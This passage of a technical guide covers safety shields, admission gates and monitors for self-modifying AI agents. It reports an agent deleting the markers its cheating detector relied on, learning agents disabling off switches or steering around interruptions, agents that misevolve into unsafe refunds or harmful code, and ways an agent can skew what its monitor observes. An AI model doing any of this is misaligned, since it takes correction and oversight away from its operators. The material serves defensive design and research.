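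Automatic updates can also loosen the protection. The exception for package managers was sensible when the agent could only install packages. If the agent gains a tool for publishing them, the exception may let it publish private data. Maintainers can safely use the learning methods to propose changes, but they should review any change that permits something new as carefully as they would a new tool.

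### A procedure for admitting a tool

Suppose a shop's agent can look up orders and edit customers' bank details, and its operators want to add a tool that pays refunds. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Keep the tool blocked and register it.** Record its supplier, its version and the description that the model will read. Jin and colleagues warn that such descriptions can contain hidden instructions to the model, so a person should read them first.
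2. **List what the tool can affect.** The refund tool moves money and changes the order database. For a tool that runs code, the list has to include everything that the operating system lets the program do.
3. **Find out what the tool checks itself.** *Reason Less, Verify More* tested agents on airline bookings with tools that carried out any well-formed call, even if company policy forbade it. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message. In a shop whose tools enforced their own rules, extra gates added little. If the refund tool accepts any amount, the shield has to compare the amount with what the customer paid.
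4. **Add the tool to the shield's model and compute a new shield.** If this leaves some states without a safe action, limit the tool or reject it. A refund may be impossible to reverse, so the operators might set a limit of 500 dollars a day. If they review all refunds once a week, they can lose at most 3,500 dollars before they notice. They also have to make sure that the fallback can block the tool.
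5. **Compute the closure with the existing tools.** Include the tools of every agent that can exchange data with this one. Here, the agent could change a customer's bank details and then pay a refund into the new account, although neither tool is dangerous without the other. The shield could require a person to confirm any refund to an account that has changed recently.
6. **Test the rules in both directions.** Try calls that the shield should block and calls that it should allow. In the airline tests, a set of four gates raised the success rate of a small model from 29.6% to 42.0%. One gate, which was right in all 161 of its rejections, accounted for nearly all of this, while another was right only 5% of the time. Operators will soon want to switch off a gate that is wrong so often.
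7. **Start without real effects.** As in the staged replacement that Sha and colleagues described in 1995, the software can first record the agent's refund calls without executing them. The operators can then allow small refunds and raise the limit as part of the agent's permission level.
8. **Approve only what was tested.** A new version, a changed description or wider permissions make it a different tool. Adding any other tool also means repeating step 5, because the refund tool may be safe with today's tools and unsafe with the next one.

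People do most of this work, which is manageable when an agent gains a few tools a year but not when it writes new ones every day.

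## When the agent rewrites its own instructions, memory or code

Suppose the water tank's agent replaces its entire planning program. The new program still sends only "open" or "close", and a shield that the agent cannot edit still checks every command. The tank's safety guarantee holds for every policy, including the new program, so nobody has to read the new code to know that the tank is safe.

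Now suppose the rewrite also smooths the noisy level readings by replacing each one with the average of the last five, and the shield uses the same average. While the tank fills at 2 litres a second, the average is 4 litres behind the true level, so the tank holds 99 litres when the reading is 95. The shield lets the valve stay open for another second, and the level can reach 101 litres. The agent has not changed the shield, but the shield's guarantee no longer holds because it no longer receives the true level.

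### The write boundary

The *write boundary* separates what the agent can change from what it cannot. A guarantee still holds after any rewrite if the agent cannot change the shield, the data the shield reads, the action interface, or the software that sends every action through the shield. If a rewrite changes any of these, engineers have to verify the changed part before relying on the guarantee again.

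An agent that improves itself also needs an admission gate, an external check that decides which changes may persist. This gate needs the same protection, because an agent that could edit it could get changes approved by making the test easier. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a "protected verification layer" that contains the following: the evaluator, access to the test data, the code that approves changes, and the record of how much risk earlier decisions have used up. Approval under the old rules does not authorize a change to those rules.

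File permissions alone do not prevent the agent from changing the shield. The agent may be able to edit a script that an administrator's account runs every night, or a template that the deployment software copies into the shield's settings. Engineers therefore have to find everything that can alter each of the shield's files and inputs, directly or indirectly.

Some agents also change their own code while it is running. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which rewrites itself by "monkey patching", or replacing functions in a running program. If the shield is a function in the same program, such an agent could replace it without changing any files. The shield should therefore run as a separate process under its own account, and only that account should hold the passwords needed for real actions.

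An agent's memory needs its own restrictions. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from permission to let it influence a later action. For example, a shop's agent may be allowed to store a customer's email but not to follow instructions in it. If the shield requires an identity check before a refund, it should look for that check in the identity service's records, not in a note the agent wrote.

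Even with a secure boundary, operators need grounds for accepting a rewrite. The shield prevents only the harms listed in its specification, and a bad rewrite can make the agent useless or more likely to cause harms that nobody listed.

### Proving that a change is good

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, sets the highest standard for accepting a rewrite. The machine runs a program together with a search for proofs about that program. It rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite is more useful than keeping its current code and continuing to search for something better. The rewrite may also replace the proof search. The proof depends on the machine's formal description of its goals and environment, so a machine with a badly chosen goal could prove that a harmful change is useful.

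Wu and colleagues point out that the formal description can include probabilities, so uncertainty does not rule out a proof. But such a description and a proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system. To prove that a new instruction helps a shop's agent handle complaints, someone would first have to write down axioms about customers.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, requires much less. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it follows one fixed rule, such as never using memory outside its own area, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient does not have to trust the supplier, because checking the proof is simple even though finding it may be hard. A self-modifying agent could act as the supplier, and the component that controls writes to its instructions, memory or code could act as the recipient.

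A 1953 theorem by Henry Rice rules out any procedure that correctly decides, for every possible program, whether it will misbehave. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *an analysis of systemic risk and architectural requirements*, cites the theorem to argue that no general static property can guarantee that a self-modifying program avoids prohibited outcomes. But the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and a gate can reject any program that arrives without one. The tank's shield needs no proof about whatever program sends the commands.

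Proofs are therefore most useful for small pieces of code that cross the write boundary, such as the averaging function. The level rises by at most 2 litres a second and falls by at most 1, so if the individual readings are exact, simple arithmetic proves that the true level is never more than 4 litres above the average or 2 litres below it. Engineers could then keep the function and adjust the shield, lowering the limit for opening the valve from 93 litres to 89 and raising the limit for closing it from 4 litres to 6.

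### Testing changes instead

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proofs with tests, because proving that most changes are beneficial is "impossible in practice". Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes it as a coding agent that rewrites its own code to get better at programming. It works in a loop:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
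2. The parent edits its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The software tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent still works, and otherwise discards it.

The archive keeps many agents, not only the best one, because a change that helps little at first may lead to a better agent several generations later. According to the forum post, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds.

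The tests also gave the agent a way to cheat. The Decoder reports that the system learned to flag when an agent falsely claimed to have run tests. But in some runs it removed the markers that this detection relied on, which improved its score without solving the problem. It could do this because the markers were part of the code it could rewrite, whereas the detector should have been outside the agent's write access.

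The researchers ran the agents in isolation, limited what they could modify and recorded every change. They also kept the software that manages the archive and selects parents out of the agents' reach, but described opening it to modification as future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can already edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Engineers of such systems have to decide explicitly which checks remain fixed, because the design no longer determines this.

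### An admission gate outside the agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine searches for better agents before anyone uses them. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate for agents that modify themselves while they work. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the agent changes only a collection of written rules that it can consult. It cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of accepted rules. The process has four stages, which the researchers call Detect, Notice, Heal and Validate:

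1. After every turn, the software scores the agent's progress and coherence from 0 to 1. It reacts if the score stays low without improving for ten steps, or falls more than 0.15 below its previous best. It then checks for a concrete error, such as a wrong tool call, because a low score halfway through a long task may only mean that the agent has not finished.
2. The software writes a notice to a workspace outside the conversation. If it has found a concrete error, it also stores the session as a test case.
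3. The agent reads the notice, examines what went wrong and writes a new rule, for instance to verify a file's location before deleting it.
4. The gate replays up to three earlier failures of the same kind and up to two "protected" cases, in which the agent did well on some measure. The rule may stay if it improves the target measure by at least 0.05 in one of the failures, and no measure drops by 0.05 or more in any of the replayed cases.

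Tayebati and colleagues tested this with four models on office, command-line and customer-service tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate accepted 1,244. Of the 383 rules it rejected after a replay, 211 had fixed the problem they targeted but damaged something that worked before. A gate that checked only whether the original problem was gone would have accepted all 211.

Some of these conflicts may be noise. The gate makes 20 comparisons (four measures on each of five replayed cases), and agents vary from run to run, so a drop of 0.05 can occur by chance. But the gate can also miss real damage, because it checks at most two protected cases and doesn't select them for their relevance to the new rule.

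#### When the gate is weaker

When a task cannot be replayed, the gate lets the rule take effect for three more sessions and accepts it if the failure becomes less frequent. If there are no earlier records, the gate treats the earlier failure rate as 100%, so a rule passes even if the failure recurs in two of the three sessions. This test includes no protected cases. The gate rejected no rules on the command-line tasks, which could not be replayed.

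A rule on trial already influences the agent's behaviour, because the gate could not otherwise measure its effect. If the agent pays refunds or deletes files, a bad rule may do damage during the trial. The shield therefore has to stay active throughout, and trials should begin with actions that have no real effects, as with a new tool.

Rules that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. In one series of office tasks, the agent initially scored 0.017 higher with the harness than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the last quarter of the tasks, it scored 0.016 lower with the harness, while the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted each other or crowded the agent's context. A second check, which replays all stored cases with all active rules, did not catch the decline. It looks for a drop of at least 0.05 in an individual case, and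 this loss was smaller and spread over many tasks.

Agents with the harness completed more of their tasks in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. The harness raised costs by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that accepted every rule immediately, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the gate. They also assume that the agent is not trying to get around the gate.

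### Changes that improve performance and reduce safety

The harness measures whether the agent completes its tasks, so it could accept a rule that makes the agent both more successful and more dangerous. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such unintended harmful development *misevolution*. They tested agents before and after changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow, and then tried simple remedies.

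In the memory test, a coding agent built on a large Qwen model collected strategies from ordinary software repairs. In the workflow test, an optimisation program reorganised another coding agent's workflow to improve its programming. Both agents were then asked to write harmful programs. A separate test gave seven models a record of past customer cases and ratings, and checked whether the models sacrificed someone's interests to repeat what had earned high ratings.

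| Change and measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of repairs: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of repairs: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory of customer cases: unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

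The remedies were short instructions. The one for memory was two sentences instructing the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. Each remedy helped, but none restored the original level of safety.

The new workflow generated three answers and selected the best one. When a request was harmful, the selection step tended to favour the most complete program, which could also be the most dangerous. The workflow looked harmless, and a person reviewing its code would probably have approved it.

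Models that trained themselves on their own data also became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, although the data contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Memory could change behaviour much more abruptly. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, the agent remained stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed between two measurements ten rounds apart. Operators who test only once a month could miss this for weeks, so it is better to test after every accepted change to memory as well as on a schedule.

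Tools were the fourth route. When agents wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it in a more sensitive one, an average of 65.5% of test cases ended unsafely. When agents considered outside software with hidden malicious code, even the most careful model refused only 7.3% of it. Explicitly telling that model to check for danger raised its refusal rate to 69%.

#### The follow-up with newer models

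*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests with 11 models available by January 2026. In customer service, ten of the models gave unsafe responses in at most 10% of cases without the memory and in at least 90% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields tested. The memory's effect was less clear in sales, where the other ten models gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of cases without it.

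The effect of the reminder about memory varied by model and field. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses fell from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. For two other models, the rate in sales rose from 80% to 100%. The 40 cases covered four fields, or about ten cases each, so this increase amounts to two cases per model and may be chance.

For malicious software from the internet, the unsafe rate ranged from 82% to 95%. A safety reminder reduced it from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro but made no difference for ByteDance's Seed-OSS, which stayed at 89%. For reused tools, the unsafe rate ranged from 24% to 56%, and one model became less safe with the reminder. Maintainers therefore cannot assume that a fix that works for one model will work for its successor.

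The agents in these tests had no shield. A shop's shield that blocks every refund the customer has not requested would do so regardless of what the agent has learned about ratings. But the customer in the simulation did request the unreasonable refund, so this rule would have allowed it. Misevolution is most dangerous where the shield's specification has such a gap.

Because a useful change can still be unsafe, an admission gate should include safety tests among its protected cases. Tayebati and colleagues say their gate could handle safety tests the same way as its other measures, but they have not tried this.

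### An error budget for a series of changes

Even a careful gate sometimes accepts a bad change, and an agent that keeps proposing changes gives it many opportunities. Suppose an agent proposes twenty changes, none of them an improvement, and the gate has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If these errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong acceptance is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

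Many systems do not control the error even for a single change. They accept any change that scores better on a small set of test problems, reusing the same problems each time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this with a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports whatever looks significant. In experiments where no real improvement was available, agents with this rule accepted 13 to 21 useless or harmful changes per run. The experiments used small models and changed only the models' instructions.

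#### Testing by betting

ZayxShawn's alternative treats each comparison as a bet. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and the gate ignores every problem that both solve or both fail. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Whenever only the new version solves a problem, the stake grows by half, and whenever only the old version does, the stake shrinks by half. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate accepts the change when the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins:

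1.5⁷ ≈ 17 and 1.5⁸ ≈ 26

The gate can stop testing as soon as the evidence is sufficient, without increasing the risk of error. In experiments where no change was a real improvement, it accepted almost no changes. But its 5% limit applies to each change separately, so it doesn't solve the 64% problem.

#### Dividing the total

To limit the risk over the whole series, the gate can divide a total budget among the changes. If the shares add up to 5%, the probability of even one wrong acceptance is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. With a known number of changes, the gate can use equal shares. For an open-ended series, Wu and colleagues suggest shares that shrink as follows, where δ is the total budget and *k* is the number of the test:

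α*ₖ* = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1))

However many tests the agent requests, these shares never add up to more than δ. The price is that later changes need stronger evidence. For the betting test above, this means:

| Division | Share for the 1st test | Share for the 10th test | Share for the 20th test | Wins in a row needed at the 20th test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5% for every test | 5% | 5% | 5% | 8 |
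| Equal shares of 5% for 20 tests | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 15 |
| Shrinking shares of 5% | 2.5% | 0.045% | 0.012% | 23 |

A strict gate can miss real improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated that one of their tests, with at most 512 observations, would detect a certain small improvement 29% of the time at the 5% level but only 5% of the time at the tenth share of a lifetime budget. They also proved that if such a budget is combined with a limit on how strong the evidence from each test can be, the expected number of accepted changes over an unlimited series is finite, so the agent would eventually stop changing.

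In four simulated settings, dividing the budget reduced the share of runs that wrongly accepted any change from 3.35–3.95% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the wrongly accepted changes it prevented would have had no effect, and the agents ended up performing slightly worse. Dividing the budget is therefore most useful when wrongly accepting a change would do serious damage.

The gate must also count failed and interrupted tests against the budget. If a restart resets the count, an agent whose changes crash the gate gets a new budget each time. In Wu and colleagues' design, the software therefore permanently records each test's share of the budget before revealing any results.

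#### Limiting the share of bad changes

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) control a less demanding quantity, the expected proportion of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. In the simplest version, the gate divides the budget equally among the tests, then multiplies each test's portion by one more than the number of changes accepted so far. With a 5% budget for twenty tests, the first test gets 0.25%. After four acceptances, the next test gets 1.25%. Each accepted change therefore makes later tests easier for the agent to pass.

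In experiments on question answering and programming, 2.8% of accepted changes did not improve the agent, compared with 45.6% when the gate accepted every change that scored higher. Limiting this share is a sensible target for performance, where later improvements can make up for a few bad changes, but it is less suitable for safety, because good changes cannot make up for one that exposes customers' data.

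Their gate may also accept slightly harmful changes, as long as each loss stays below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, twenty such changes could add up to a loss of almost 20 points. Comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the current one would reveal this slow decline.

All these calculations concern only the measure that the gate tests, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not limit rare catastrophic losses. The guarantee also depends on what the gate has tested. If an agent rewrites its training procedure, a good result from one model trained that way does not establish that the next one will be good. Reusing old test problems can also make a change look better than it is, so the gate needs fresh tests or a correction for reuse.

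### What a rollback has to restore

Because some bad changes will get through, operators need a way to undo them. Suppose that in its seventh change, the shop's agent adopts a rule that refunds lead to good ratings. The ninth change summarises the agent's memory, including this rule, and the twelfth turns the summary into a standard procedure, which a second agent then copies. Deleting the original rule now achieves very little, because the lesson remains in the summary and in both agents' procedures.

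Chen and colleagues call such later products descendants of the change, and found little evidence in the research they surveyed that existing methods can repair them. Operators can restore the agent to its state before the seventh change and put each later change through the gate again, or they can remove only the descendants, which requires a record of what each change drew on. Restoring the agent loses more useful work but is safer when the record is incomplete. Either way, operators must also check other agents that received copies.

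A complete backup includes the model's weights, memory, instructions, tools, code and settings. It must be stored where the agent cannot write to it. If the agent trains itself, the backup also needs the internal state of the training program. When Wu and colleagues installed a new version of an image classifier, they copied this state too and compared digital fingerprints to check that the next round started from the right version.

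A rollback should return the agent's state to the earlier version but leave the shield's record of the tank and the error budget as they are. If operators restore the tank's entire computer from an hour-old backup, the shield's record may show that the valve has been closed for a long time, although it opened one second ago. The shield could then let the agent close the valve too early. Restoring the error budget to its earlier level would ignore the risks the gate has already taken.

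The gate's test cases also need checking. While the bad rule was active, conversations with generous refunds may have scored highly, and the gate may have stored them as protected cases. It could then reject the correction for lowering those scores.

Restoring a backup cannot reverse refunds the agent has already paid or take back files it has sent to a stranger. Wu and colleagues also mention spent resources and missed opportunities. The shield should therefore limit irreversible actions while a change is new, even if the change has passed every test.

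After the rollback, operators should repeat the test that exposed the problem. They should run it again once the agent has resumed learning, because it may relearn the same behavior from the same customers and rating system.

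## When the agent can influence the monitor

A write boundary stops the agent from editing the monitor, but the agent can often change what the monitor observes. Suppose the water tank's gauge calculates the level from the pressure at the bottom, and engineers calibrated it with cold water. Water at 90 degrees Celsius is about 3% less dense, so the gauge reads too low when the water is hot. The agent can cause this error using only permitted valve settings. If it keeps the valve closed for a long time while the heater runs, the gauge reads just under 93 litres when the tank contains 96. The shield then lets the valve open, and three seconds later the tank may contain 102 litres.

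In this case, the agent influences the monitor by changing the part of the world that the monitor observes, which breaks the assumption that the shield reads the true state. The same assumption fails when the agent acts where there are no sensors.

The agent can also influence the monitor through its own outputs. Suppose a monitor approves a shop's refunds if the agent's note gives a good reason. By writing the note, the agent largely decides whether the refund is paid, so the shield no longer has final control over it.

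An agent can also influence a learned monitor through the monitor's training signal or data, because the agent produces many of the runs that the monitor learns from. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a day's refunds exceed the previous month's daily average by more than half. If refunds grow by 10% a month, the alarm may never go off, even though refunds triple within a year (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). The monitor's baseline has shifted with the agent's behaviour without anyone editing the monitor, which breaks the assumption that the shield stays intact. If engineers refit the environment model to the same data, the model may no longer cover everything the real environment can do.

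All of this can happen by accident. It becomes more dangerous when training gives the agent an incentive to avoid the monitor. Whether training does this depends on how the agent learns from being overruled.

### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wants the boxes carried in and shuts it down only to protect it from the rain.

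Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy and not as part of the task:

INT(π)(*a* | *s*) = θ*I*(*s*) · πᴵᴺᵀ(*a* | *s*) + (1 − θ*I*(*s*)) · π(*a* | *s*)

Here π is the agent's own policy and πᴵᴺᵀ is the policy that takes over, such as a fallback controller. *I*(*s*) is the probability that the switching rule calls for an interruption in state *s*, and θ is the probability that this call takes effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, even as θ rises to 1.

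Two standard learning methods differ in this respect. Both keep a table *Q*(*s*, *a*) that estimates the future reward after action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ maxₐ′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that the system takes next

In both formulas, *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. If the fallback takes over in *s*′, Sarsa uses the fallback's action, so any reward lost to the interruption lowers the estimated value of the action that led there. Q-learning uses the best action in *s*′ whether or not the agent gets to take it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it draws the next action, *a*′, from the agent's own policy.

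### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this to any safety layer that changes actions. They add one function to the standard Markov decision process:

*P*ₐ(*a* | π, *s*)

A function can describe how a shield or supervisor changes an agent's behavior by giving the probability that the system executes action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. In a simple case, a preemptive shield gives forbidden actions a probability of zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. Because the function takes the whole policy as an input, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere before letting it act.

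An agent can respond to such a layer in two ways. It has an *adversarial state incentive* if it prefers states in which the layer interferes less, for example because an off switch no longer works there. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it prefers choices, or a form of policy, that the layer is less likely to overrule in the current step. The first corresponds roughly to influence through the world, and the second to influence through the agent's outputs.

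Which incentives arise depends on the objective that the learning method pursues. Without overrides, all the objectives below lead to the same optimal behaviour. With overrides, they come apart:

| Objective | How it values what comes next | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation (evolution strategies) | By the total reward received, overrides included | Yes | Yes |
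| Bellman optimality (Q-learning) | By the best next action, as if it would be executed | No | No |
| Virtual policy value ("virtual Sarsa") | By the action that the agent's policy would choose | No | No |
| Empirical policy value ("empirical Sarsa") | By the action that the system executes | Yes | No |

Suppose a task pays 10, an interruption stops half of all runs before they pay anything, and a detour costing 1 prevents the interruption. A reward maximiser compares

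10 − 1 = 9 with 0.5 × 10 = 5

and takes the detour. A learner with the Bellman optimality objective compares 9 with 10, because it values the direct route as if nobody would interrupt it, and it does not take the detour. A learner with the empirical policy value objective does take it, because the interruption comes after the choice of route.

More generally, a reward maximiser gains from the detour whenever the reward it gives up by taking it is less than the probability of an interruption times the value of the task. If only 10% of runs were interrupted, this detour would bring no gain. An agent therefore has the strongest reason to avoid a safety layer that often stops valuable work.

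The figure of 10 also depends on how the software records an interruption. If the log contains the executed action, "stop", the missing reward counts against stopping. If the log contains the agent's proposal, "continue", with a reward of zero, the estimate for continuing falls to 5, and even Q-learning learns to take the detour.

In the earlier example, penalties worked better than substituted actions for Phan and colleagues' pendulum controller. That controller could not influence the monitor, so it could avoid penalties only by acting safely. An agent that can influence the monitor could also reduce its penalties by avoiding detection. With such an agent, recording the executed action without a penalty is safer, even though the agent will depend on the shield.

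### What the experiments found

Langlois and Everitt tested the objectives in a small environment where the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one. In 10% of cases, it ends up in the task it did not choose. The reward function has a flaw. Exploiting it gives a reward of 3 in the real task and 1 in the simulation, while doing the task as intended gives 2 and 0. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which reduces the agent's reward by 3.

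| Method | Task chosen | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in the real task | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

The last column follows from the stated rewards and the 10% chance of a switch. Each method behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs. An honest agent would have earned 1.8, so none of the methods led to honest work. Langlois and Everitt still consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward function has a flaw. The worst outcome came with a high reward and a quiet supervisor.

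In a second environment, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. A third environment contained a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward but made most of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored this effect too and drank the whisky, while the other two methods avoided it. A designer can treat the two cases differently by choosing which action to log. For the whisky, the log should contain the action before it is randomized, so that the agent learns to avoid the harm.

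### Why the results may not transfer

The proofs describe what the methods learn in the limit, after trying every action in every state infinitely often. An agent can't do this if a shield always blocks some of its actions. Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem by letting some interruptions fail. In one of their schedules, the probability θ that an interruption takes effect is 1 − *c*/√*n* after *n* visits to a state, where *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* = 1, one interruption in 100 would still fail after 10,000 visits. They leave open whether θ can rise faster. A shield that has to block every unsafe action can allow this kind of exploration only in a simulator.

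The proofs also assume a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. Large neural networks have no such table, and developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, in one additional environment, where it behaved differently from all the other algorithms. They left the explanation to future work. We therefore can't tell from the table of objectives whether a language model will learn to avoid overrides.

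A trained model may not pursue its training reward at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to collect a coin but learned to run to the right, because the coin was always on that side. The paper tries to measure how much language models seek reward, which theory alone cannot establish.

Engineers can also test their own training process. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This suggests training one copy of the agent in a simulator where the detour prevents the interruption, and another in a simulator where the detour has no effect on it. If only the first copy takes the detour, the training process has taught it to avoid interruptions. Changing the simulator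 after training would not reveal this, because a frozen policy cannot adapt.

### Use sensors that fail in different ways

A second pressure gauge in the hot tank would make the same error as the first. A float measures the height of the surface, so it would show about 96 litres, and the shield would keep the valve closed. The shield should use the higher of the two readings for its upper limits and the lower one for its lower limits. A growing gap between the readings shows engineers that something is affecting one of the sensors.

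If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If the same cause misleads both, both can miss the same 10%. Two copies of one language model that read the same text are probably closer to the second case. Adding a second monitor also increases false alarms. If each monitor raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless runs, up to 4% of harmless runs will have at least one.

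### Keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward

If an alarm lowers the agent's reward, training favours anything that prevents alarms. This includes both safe behaviour and dangerous behaviour that the monitor misses, and the reward does not distinguish between them.

A language model can influence a monitor that reads its *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI aims not to grade this text during reinforcement learning, but disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally done so for several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough of this grading would make the text less useful to monitors. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis.

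Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an error exposed about 8% of the Mythos model's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error had affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. A written rule is not enough, so developers need an automatic check of what each grader receives.

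A monitor's verdicts can also influence an agent without entering its reward. If operators train twenty versions and deploy the one with the fewest alarms, they select for low alarm counts much as an evolution strategy would. To audit the result, they can keep a second monitor whose verdicts play no part in training or selection. The drawback is again that the agent depends on its shield.

### Freeze the monitor or update it

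A frozen monitor does not adapt to the agent's data. In the refund example, a fixed limit of 1.5 times the original average raises an alarm after five months of growth at 10% a month, because 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6. But it would also raise an alarm if refunds grew because the shop had gained customers, and a frozen monitor cannot learn about new dangers.

A monitor that is updated may absorb the agent's influence, and guards that evolve with the agent face this risk. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system. To remove its incentive to manipulate people, designers train it on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not on real clicks. If the designers build this model from past data on how users reacted to recommendations, the system's policy still depends on how it changes people. The original diagram of the system did not show this link. Kenton and colleagues conclude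 that such diagrams are reliable only if nothing else in the system influences the mechanisms they treat as fixed.

Maintainers can reduce the problem by updating the monitor with evidence that the agent does not control, such as the warehouse's record of returned goods. They should also label a random sample of runs, not only those the monitor flagged, because otherwise the monitor is never trained on the problems it missed. They have to inspect 299 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a problem that occurs in 1% of runs. They can also keep the old version of the monitor running beside the new one, and a person should review every case that only the old version would have blocked.

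### Check effects before explanations

For a refund, the shield can compare the amount with the original payment and check the warehouse's records for the return. A false explanation from the agent doesn't change the payment or the warehouse's records. But some harms become visible only after the action, whereas the agent's chain of thought may reveal a plan beforehand.

How much this text reveals can change from one model to the next. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this lack of control as reassuring. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor and called for auditing methods beyond the chain of thought. Maintainers therefore have to retest this kind of monitor for every new model.

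Developers can improve monitoring by using more computation. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one at low reasoning effort and be easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

An agent's explanations are most useful to a monitor as a reason to stop an action. For example, the monitor can block a refund because the explanation is suspicious, even if the refund passes every check on its effects. It should not approve a refund that fails any of those checks, however convincing the explanation is. The agent then can't use a misleading explanation to get anything the checks don't already allow.

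Some harms appear only over a whole run, as when many small refunds add up to a large loss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a long-running model and added monitoring of complete runs after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not captured. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, the company now combines signals from inside the model with the model's reasoning and tool use, and halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts once a second can act 1,800 times in that period, so the shield should allow only reversible actions until staff have resolved the alert.

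## Check that the fallback controller can still reach a safe state

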